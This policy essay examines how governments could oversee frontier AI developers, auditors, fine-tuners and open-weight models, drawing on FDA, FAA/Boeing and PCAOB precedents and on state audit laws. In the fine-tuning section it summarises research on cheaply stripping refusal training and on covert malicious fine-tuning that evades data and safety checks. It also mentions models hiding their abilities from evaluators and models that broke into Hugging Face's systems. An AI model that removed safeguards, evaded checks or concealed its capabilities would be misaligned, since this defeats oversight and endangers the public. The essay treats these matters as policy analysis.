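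Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If a model does nothing dangerous in *n* independent tests, testers can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 30,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, which would mean 100 failures a day for a model that carries out a million tasks a day. The 3/*n* bound assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't recognise them. Drug trials miss rare side effects too, but the FDA can have a drug withdrawn when they appear, while nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released.

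Carpenter and Carson Ezell considered these difficulties in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They concluded that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and its possible harms are so uncertain. They thought better testing methods and experience with other AI regulation could make approval more workable later. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and urges governments to consider approval seriously, but it too lists several steps to take before applying it to frontier models.

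Models also change after release. Once the FDA has approved a product, the company needs further approval for some manufacturing changes but not others. The FDA aims to review most of the changes that need approval within four months, which would be too slow for a model that changes almost every week. An AI regulator would have to let most updates through without review and define which ones to hold, such as any update that made a model much better at breaking into computers. The developer would usually be the first to know whether an update had done that.

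### Danger before there is a product

A drug can't do much harm to the public before anyone takes it, and the FDA oversees the trials in which people first take it. An AI model can be dangerous as soon as training gives it the relevant abilities. Smith gives the example of another country stealing a new model from a poorly secured data centre before its developer has applied to release it. A developer that uses a model only inside the company might never apply.

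Smith therefore discusses licences at three stages. Microsoft, for example, might need one for the data centre where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI might need one to begin training and another to release the trained model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, cite the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* in describing how drug regulation controls development as well as sale. They suggest that contact with the regulator at every stage would mean fewer surprises after approval.

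Earlier checks would cover more of the danger but would give up part of the advantage of approving products. Three decisions for each of 15 models a year would mean 45 decisions. More importantly, reviewers deciding whether a company can be trusted to train a dangerous model would have to know the company almost as well as a supervisor does, so their workload would again depend on the number of companies.

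### Would American courts allow it?

Opponents of model licensing in the United States could argue that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are suspicious of rules that require official permission before speaking. In the 1990s a federal court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, who had challenged the requirement that he get a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written.

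Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. People can read and discuss an algorithm, while weights mainly serve as instructions for a computer. They also expect courts to accept a licensing system that treats applicants fairly, even if some protection applies. But the Bernstein case did not set a binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never settled how far software counts as speech.

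A second objection is that no agency has the authority. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. An agency could not safely stretch an existing law to cover frontier models, so Congress would have to pass a new one.

Developers could also complain of unfair procedure. A company that had permission to train a model and spent $1 billion doing so might claim a right to a hearing before officials refused to let it release the model. Mark and Scher consider this a minor risk, as long as the law states clearly what each permission entitles a developer to do and when that entitlement begins.

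They see slow American rulemaking as the biggest legal obstacle. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and answer them, and opponents can then challenge the final version in court. By the time a rule on testing took effect, it might describe models that nobody was training any more. Congress could avoid that process by putting the tests directly into the law, but it would have to pass another law whenever the tests needed updating.

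## Inspection delegated to manufacturers and private auditors

A regulator that can't hire enough reviewers can delegate inspection to private auditors or the regulated company's own employees, while its officials concentrate on whatever they consider riskiest. American aviation regulators have done this for decades, and investors similarly rely on private accounting firms. Several American states now want private auditors to check AI developers.

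Delegation also creates the task of overseeing the checkers. This takes fewer people than doing every check, but they have to know enough about the work to recognise a bad check.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new American airliner and the way its maker builds it. In March 2019 the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all this work itself would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

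The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises companies to run units that approve designs, test results and finished aircraft on its behalf. About 80 organisations had this authority in 2019. The unit's members are company employees, but they represent the FAA when they sign an approval. For a new aircraft, the company writes a certification plan for each system, and the FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to delegate.

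An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 members of Boeing's unit at that time, or one official for every 33 members. At that ratio, an AI regulator with sixty experts could oversee 2,000 company checkers, or 15 at each of 133 developers, but the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX shows why this estimate is too optimistic.

### What the FAA didn't know about the 737 MAX

The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The plane had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change.

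A panel of experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities reviewed the certification in 2019. It did not object to heavy delegation, provided the regulator stays closely enough involved. But the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The panel recommended reviewing whether the office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced engineers.

Boeing's checkers also had divided loyalties. In a 2016 company survey that a House committee later obtained, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee found cases where members of the unit knew of a problem but did not tell the FAA. In February 2021 the inspector general concluded that the unit's structure did not ensure its members' independence, and that FAA engineers were struggling to do their own certification work while overseeing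 Boeing's.

An AI regulator would also rely mostly on the developer's description to decide which updates to review itself rather than delegate, and a developer could mistakenly describe a new training method as a minor update.

### Tighter control and a partial return to delegation

Congress tightened the system in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve members of the big manufacturers' units individually and to give them advisers inside the agency. The law also bans companies from interfering with the members' work. The FAA may not delegate the approval of certain novel, safety-critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to them. These measures take officials' time, so they reduce the savings that delegation was meant to produce.

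An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit, giving managers fewer chances to retaliate against the unit's members. The panel thought managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a nearly new Boeing 737 in flight. The fault this time was in manufacturing rather than design. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that the agency had been too hands-off, relying too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. The FAA sent more inspectors into the factories and limited Boeing's production of the plane to 38 a month. In October 2024, the inspector general still judged the FAA's methods for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems ineffective.

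The FAA has since restored delegation in stages. It had taken over the final safety sign-off for each new 737 MAX in 2019 and each 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of this work, with the company and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The next month it raised the production limit to 42. It also renewed Boeing's wider authority until mid-2028, for three years instead of the usual five.

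Alternating inspections between officials and the company lets officials keep their skills and compare their results with the company's, as state and federal bank examiners can with each other's. An AI regulator could test every second major release itself. It would still need enough testers for half the work, a far smaller reduction in staff than the FAA's old ratio was supposed to allow.

### Who audits the auditors of company accounts

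Private firms audit the accounts of public companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects those firms. Congress created the board in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. Its inspectors choose a sample of audits, often the riskier ones, and review the firm's working papers.

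In 2023, inspectors of financial audits found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed, meaning that the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. At the four largest American firms, it was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. These rates overstate how common deficiencies are across all audits, because the sample leans towards risky ones. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, accountants have detailed standards, professional exams and two decades of inspections. AI auditors have almost none of this, so their early work will probably be worse.

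The client pays the auditor, but the law is meant to limit the client's influence. A committee of the client's independent directors hires the audit firm, the partner in charge must change every five years, and the firm is barred from selling the client many other services. The PCAOB is funded mostly by fees on listed companies and brokers, so the audit firms it inspects don't control its budget.

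Even so, both layers can fail. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to review. It agreed in 2019 to pay a $50 million penalty. In 2024 the SEC shut down a smaller firm, BF Borgers, over audit failures that affected more than 1,500 company filings.

The PCAOB has come under political pressure. In 2025 the House voted to abolish it and move its work to the SEC, but the provision didn't survive in the Senate. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new PCAOB chairman and approved a budget of $362 million for the year, about 9% less than in 2025. That is still about 36 times the yearly funding of the American centre that tests AI models, and it pays only for overseeing auditors, not for the audits themselves.

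### The first laws on AI audits

Lawmakers are increasingly turning to evaluators who audit AI systems for the companies that build them, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). So far, the laws and bills differ considerably in the tasks they assign to these evaluators.

| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Require a yearly audit of each large frontier developer | Signed in July 2026, audits from 2028 |
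| Massachusetts Senate provision | Require independent tests for catastrophic risk every four months | In negotiation, lapses if not passed by 5 January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Have the state designate expert verification organisations, which developers may choose to use | Signed in September 2026, criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register with the state | Signed in September 2026, compulsory from January 2029 |
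| Federal FRONTIER Act | Require independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size | Introduced in July 2026, not yet on the House floor in mid-September |

Illinois requires audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and must assess the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must show auditors unredacted versions of what they publish, and the audit report must address whether the company "substantially complied", according to Wilson Sonsini. The public gets only a high-level summary, within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

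The Illinois audit mostly checks whether companies follow their own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). A developer with a vague safety framework could therefore pass more easily than one with a demanding framework. This kind of audit needs less specialist expertise, which is scarce, than judging whether a model is dangerous. It could cover more companies as a result, but it reveals less.

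The penalties are also small. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.03% of revenue, so most of the pressure to comply will have to come from publicity.

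New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but it was removed during later negotiations, in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern center.

### Testing the model in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts provision is more ambitious because the evaluators would test the models themselves. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that developers would have to hire evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, and that Anthropic disagrees with other big companies about the plan. OpenAI has warned that the requirement would cause confusion (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

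The Massachusetts proposal to require independent AI evaluations looks unlikely to pass. The state Senate put it into an economic development bill on 24 July, but the House version has no such provision, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The two chambers have been negotiating since 30 July and had still not agreed in early December. If they don't agree by 5 January, the bill will die when the session ends.

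The workload would be manageable if there were only a few developers. If each assessment took six people six weeks, or 36 person-weeks, three assessments a year at each of five developers would take 540 person-weeks, or about 12 full-time jobs. With 200 developers, the same schedule would take about 480 full-time jobs. These figures cover only the testing, not the time evaluators need to keep up with each company between assessments.

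### California's registry and verification organisations

Neither of California's new laws requires a frontier developer to have an audit. They set rules for the people who might carry one out.

SB 813 requires a state agency to decide what expertise an auditor needs to become an "independent verification organisation", and how to remove one that is incompetent or conflicted. The organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, a court may consider the audit as evidence but needn't treat it as conclusive.

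A 2025 version of the bill would have shielded developers of certified models from lawsuits over injuries and property damage, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*. According to the same analysis, the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. The shield would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and given certifiers a reason to be lenient. Dropping it was probably wise, though developers now have less reason to volunteer for certification.

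AB 1405 covers auditors who check compliance with state law for any AI system, not only frontier models. They will have to register, pay a fee and avoid conflicts of interest, and the public will be able to report misconduct, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bans them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they take part in the audit, which is weaker than the rule for senior American bank examiners.

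Overseeing private auditors costs the government money. The state agency expected an earlier version of the registry to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals the federal testing centre's yearly funding.

The Illinois and California schedules don't fit together very well. Illinois audits begin in January 2028, just as California's criteria for verification organisations fall due and a year before its registry becomes compulsory. MLex (2026) reports that business groups object to California regulating auditors before the standards exist. But somebody will be auditing developers by then anyway, and rough standards seem better than none.

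### Federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would set national rules for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also override new state requirements on the same subjects. OpenAI supports the bill, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. None of the AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

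Anthropic's June framework proposes more than a compliance audit. An outside evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, then state in a published review whether the redactions were justified and whether it agrees with the overall risk assessment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes these proposals alongside an essay in which Amodei uses the FAA as a precedent and calls for qualified third parties to test AI models. The comparison is apt, but the FAA's record with Boeing is both a precedent for blocking unsafe releases and a reason to be cautious about relying on third parties.

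### Private auditors or government assessors

Private auditors have practical advantages. METR, Apollo Research and others already have staff and working methods, while a government would need years to recruit people for the same work. Private organisations can pay more than civil service rules allow and pass the cost on to developers. They can also specialise, as SecureBio does in biological risks, and several of them can examine the same company and reach different conclusions.

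Khan argues that these advantages matter less while officials have only about five leading developers to assess. Khan contrasts this with FedRAMP, a federal programme in which accredited private firms check the security of cloud-computing services because there are too many for officials to handle. The government would also have to help build a profession of AI auditors before it could rely on one.

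If five developers needed 45 assessors, as in the earlier estimate for embedded evaluators, the assessors would cost about $16 million a year at $350,000 each. A government could easily afford to employ them directly, and it would not have to pay officials to oversee private auditors. Two hundred developers would need 1,800 assessors, more than any government seems likely to hire. Private firms could pay more and hire faster, but they would be recruiting from the same small pool.

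Khan accepts that a mixture of government and private assessment could make sense as the number of model versions grows. Government assessors could reasonably do the work that needs classified information or a judgement about danger, while private auditors check whether companies keep their promises.

### Auditors paid by the companies they check

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment with pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at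 random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

AI regulators could copy most of this. Developers would pay into a common fund, the regulator would choose the auditor, and a small government team would repeat part of each audit. Neither Illinois nor California has gone that far. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, but the developer still has to "retain" the auditor. California allows the developer to pay the auditor.

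Two parts of the Gujarat scheme, random assignment of auditors and repeat measurements, would be harder to copy for frontier AI. Random assignment would achieve little if only two or three organisations could do the audits, and with only five developers, an auditor who offends one risks losing a fifth of its possible clients. Repeating a measurement is also harder with a model than with a factory chimney, because two competent teams can reach different conclusions about whether a model is hiding its abilities.

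Auditors need access to AI models from developers, as well as money. METR used about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model that helped with the analysis came from the same family as the models involved in the attack. A public fund for computing would reduce this dependence, and at $400,000 for a major investigation, it would cost little compared with the salaries.

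*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that even well-paid and independent auditors, like embedded evaluators, could not stop a developer. When the FAA lost confidence in Boeing's checks, it took back the final sign-off and limited production. By contrast, an Illinois auditor who loses confidence in a developer can only write a critical report and hope that the Attorney General, the company's directors or the public will act on it.

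## Fine-tuners, deployers and users of open-weight models

A regulator that oversaw five frontier developers perfectly could still miss harms that arose after a model's release because a customer had fine-tuned it, a company had built it into a product, or somebody had downloaded the weights and removed the safeguards. Someone can accept every premise of the monitoring argument and still raise this objection, since it concerns what close oversight would achieve, not whether it is feasible.

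### What the developer can still control

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model sends training examples to the developer, which trains a private copy and runs it on its own computers. The customer never receives the weights. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), the developer could check who the customer is, watch for forbidden training data, limit how far customers may change the model, and revoke access. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 client organisations to 18,000 during 2023. A regulator could reach all 18,000 through one or two companies.

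The developer of a closed model also keeps the weights when deployers build on it, but it sees only part of what they do. If a hospital uses a model to draft medical notes, the developer can see requests arriving but not whether a doctor reads the notes before signing them. It could cut off the hospital's access, but it would have little basis for deciding whether to do so.

Once people can download a model's weights, the developer has little control left beyond the terms of its licence, which criminals will ignore. Monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access, as Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

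The decision to release therefore matters much more for an open-weight model. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, said it would hold back the weights of its new GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, a permanent restriction that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts with Z.ai's temporary one.

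### How widely people use open models

Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face, the main public repository, hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of existing ones. The number is surely higher now. Open models have also become more useful for work. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody did anything economically valuable with DeepSeek's R1 when it drew wide attention in January 2025, but GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

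The best recent evidence on business use is an investigation that the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published in November. The committees obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb's assistant, built on customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day.

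According to Bot Mutiny, Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer and had no continuing commercial agreement with one. An inspector at Alibaba would therefore find no customer file for Airbnb. A company can also download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product for other companies, which may never learn where the model came from. This difficulty would be the same with an American open-weight model, although the committees' chairmen have a political case to make against Chinese technology.

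Most of this use is harmless, and some of it is valuable. AISI notes that companies can run open models privately, adapt them, and keep using a version that nobody will withdraw. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used one of Z.ai's models to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. A regulator that tried to watch every fine-tuner and deployer would spend nearly all its time on people who posed no danger.

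### How well safeguards survive fine-tuning

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can undo that training cheaply. Williams and colleagues cite several early experiments. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

Fine-tuners can also weaken safeguards by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained two models further on a collection of ordinary, harmless instructions. Llama 2 complied with 0.3% of harmful requests before this training and 16% after it. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, the share rose from 5.5% to 32%. A company that customised a model for its own business might not know that it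 had weakened the model's safeguards.

Developers' screening of fine-tuning customers is not reliable either. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions 99% of the time, while evading several kinds of checks, including inspection of the training data and safety tests of the resulting model. This was a research demonstration against the defences of 2024, which developers have had reason to improve since. But a regulator can't assume that a developer knows what its fine-tuning customers have made.

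More recent evidence also suggests that users can remove or bypass the safeguards on open-weight models. AISI writes that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, and that safeguards hardly hindered its own tests of recent open models. A testing centre at the US agency NIST found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might resist prompts meant to bypass its safeguards better than other Chinese open models do, but NIST (2026) added that people who run such a model themselves can get round its safeguards anyway. The House committees estimate that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

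O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a more durable defence. They removed text about biological threats from the training data before training, so the model never learned the material. Their models, with 6.9 billion parameters, withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as earlier defences could. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The approach would also be hard to apply to hacking, because a model that writes good software has to understand how software fails.

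Fine-tuners can make a model more capable as well as less safe. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Davidson and others that examined cheap improvements, such as fine-tuning and connecting a model to tools. Most of these raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training run.

Less is known about how much harm has followed. In early 2025, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification was responsible. More serious cases have appeared since. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks this autumn used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Attackers may not need to fine-tune a model, since DeepSeek V4 Pro only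 occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks.

### The 2023 case against licensing

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan anticipated much of this in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that a licence binds only people who apply for one, and that malicious developers could train models without one. A government could look for these developers by monitoring data centres, but as training got cheaper it would have to monitor ever smaller users of computing power, in every country.

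Their example was Falcon, one of the best open models of the time. Its developers trained it on 384 graphics chips in two months, which Kapoor and Narayanan estimated would cost less than $1 million. The methods were already public, so licensing could not keep them secret. OpenAI had proposed licensing only the most powerful models. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded this might be more feasible, but expected it to help for only a few years.

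They also thought that licensing would make AI less safe by leaving it to a handful of companies. Experience in computer security suggested to them that flaws are found sooner when many people can look for them, so they wanted universities, companies and charities all to build and test advanced models. They accepted that open models carry risks of their own and need some guardrails.

The usual reply, which Ball also makes, is that monitoring frontier developers gives officials time to prepare for dangerous capabilities before they spread. Overseeing a few developers would then be worthwhile even if it never covered fine-tuners. Whether this reply succeeds depends largely on how much time officials would get.

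### How long the head start lasts

Several groups have measured the delay in much the same way. They take an open model, find closed models that did equally well on the same tests, and count the months between the releases. Epoch AI and CAISI (2026), the American testing centre under its former name, combined results from many kinds of task. *How far behind are open models?* did the same with 17 sets of tests. AISI looked only at hacking, and so did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

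| Source | What it compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability of the best open models since January | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
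| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.3 and by Claude Mythos Preview | About 5 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The higher figures for private questions are probably more accurate, because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on public questions. Results also depend on the kind of task. On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as a leading model released five months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, the DeepSeek model did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the leaders at hacking.

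The estimates for GLM-5.3 also conflict. Fasano and colleagues describe its ability to build complete attacks as similar in kind to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Barry's estimate would put it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The security firm Irregular ran another test, in which GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model but behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

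Open-weight models seem to trail the frontier by roughly four to eight months, and the gap may have narrowed for hacking. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan were right that the lead would be short, and if anything their "few years" was too long. The same level of ability takes about another six months to reach ordinary people's computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

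Half a year can still be useful to defenders. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived. But fixes must also reach users, and until they do, attackers can use published fixes to locate the flaws. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that its makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

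Close oversight could lengthen the head start, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. Suppose officials need two months to confirm a dangerous capability and software makers need four more to fix the software it threatens. If officials first see the model on release day and an open model matches it five months later, the fixes come a month too late. If a supervisor inside the company spots the capability three months before release, the fixes are ready two months early. This is a good argument for supervising the leading developers, but only for dangers that people can fix in months. Software makers can patch a browser in weeks, but preparing for a new pathogen could take years.

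A stricter licence for American companies would also do little to slow Z.ai directly, though it might slow it indirectly if it made American models harder to copy. The House committees believe that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models by distillation. If they are right, a leading developer that stopped others from distilling its models would extend the head start more than a limit on the number of American developers would.

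### When a fine-tuner counts as a provider in Europe

The European Union tries to distinguish people who adapt a model from those who have in effect made a new one. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a fine-tuner generally becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties under the AI Act, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The fine-tuner's paperwork then has to cover only the modification.

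Meta's Llama 3.1 needed about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the earlier calculation, so the threshold for becoming a provider by fine-tuning it is a third of that, 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By the same formula, a company that fine-tuned all 405 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of its own documents would use 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸, or about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is a fifty-thousandth of the threshold. To reach the threshold, it would need to train on about five trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used.

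If the fine-tuner doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the act's thresholds instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

The rule spares the AI Office from overseeing hundreds of thousands of fine-tuners, and according to Williams and colleagues, the office expected it to cover very few of them. But the rule is based on the compute used to modify a model, not on how dangerous the modified model is. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of its training compute, as do most improvements to its abilities. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If a fine-tuner used 1% of that and improved the model as much as a fivefold increase in training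 compute would, the result would perform, on some tasks at least, like a model trained with 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is well above the threshold, but the fine-tuner would have used only about a thirtieth of the compute that triggers the one-third rule.

### Regulating deployers by sector

Deployers are easier to find than fine-tuners, because many of them already have a regulator. Bank supervisors can ask how a bank's chatbot handles complaints, and health inspectors can ask who checks a hospital's automated notes. Both already visit these institutions, so the extra work for each deployer may be small. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. These duties are not yet in force.

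*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) suggests that existing agencies could deal with many of the problems that incident reports reveal, perhaps without new AI-specific powers. Reviewing those agencies' powers would also show where the gaps are. The report suggests that a rule could apply to systems based on how many people use them, instead of how much computing went into training them. A regulator would then notice an obscure fine-tuned model that suddenly gained ten million users.

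Ball and Ramakrishnan are more sceptical of rules based on how people use AI. They argue that such rules can burden the economy more than rules for developers do, because every hospital, bank and shop has to comply, and some will give up on AI. Many harmful uses, such as identity fraud, are already crimes, though Ball and Ramakrishnan would not rule out new laws against others.

Sector regulators can probably handle ordinary failures better than a central AI agency, since they know what a bad loan decision or a wrong dose looks like. They are much less likely to recognise a model that hides its abilities. They also have no authority over someone who isn't in a regulated business, such as a programmer who publishes a modified model without deploying it or a criminal who runs one at home.

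### Suing the people responsible

Courts can reach some people whom regulators miss. Tort law, under which victims sue for compensation, generally requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. Williams and colleagues point out that it covers dangers no lawmaker foresaw. A fine-tuner who adapts a model for one purpose, such as giving medical advice, should find it easier than the original developer to foresee what might go wrong.

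From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules will treat software as a product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control will be liable as if it had made the product. Courts will be able to presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. The rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so they usually will not apply to a hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model.

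Williams and colleagues see several weaknesses in relying on lawsuits. Victims rarely know enough about a model to prove who was careless, or that the carelessness caused the harm. Contracts can shift the cost from one company to another. Courts develop new doctrines slowly. The defendant also has to be identifiable and able to pay, and someone who fine-tunes a model to attack banks is unlikely to be either.

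### Duties for a few fine-tuners

Williams and colleagues propose combining several of these approaches, starting with voluntary guidance and then requiring original developers to consider, before release, how others might modify their models. OpenAI did something like this voluntarily in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) reports that before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, its researchers fine-tuned one to be as capable as they could make it at biology and hacking. It still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered. A regulator could require such a test from each developer that releases weights, and the work would grow with the number of releases rather than the number of fine-tuners.

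If serious harms continued, governments would put duties directly on some of the people who modify models. A regulator would first check whether the law already covers the original model. If it does, the modifier would have duties if they knowingly altered the safeguards significantly or had some other reason to think the result might be unacceptably dangerous. A large amount of computing or a warning from the original developer could be such a reason. The modifier would have to register, then show that the new version was safe enough or that they had contained the risk.

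This test covers models that the one-third rule misses, since removing safeguards counts however little computing it takes. The workload might be manageable. If one in a thousand of the 900,000 models on Hugging Face met the test, and each took an official a week to review, the reviews would occupy about 20 people for a year. If one in a hundred met it, they would occupy about 200, more than the AI Office employs.

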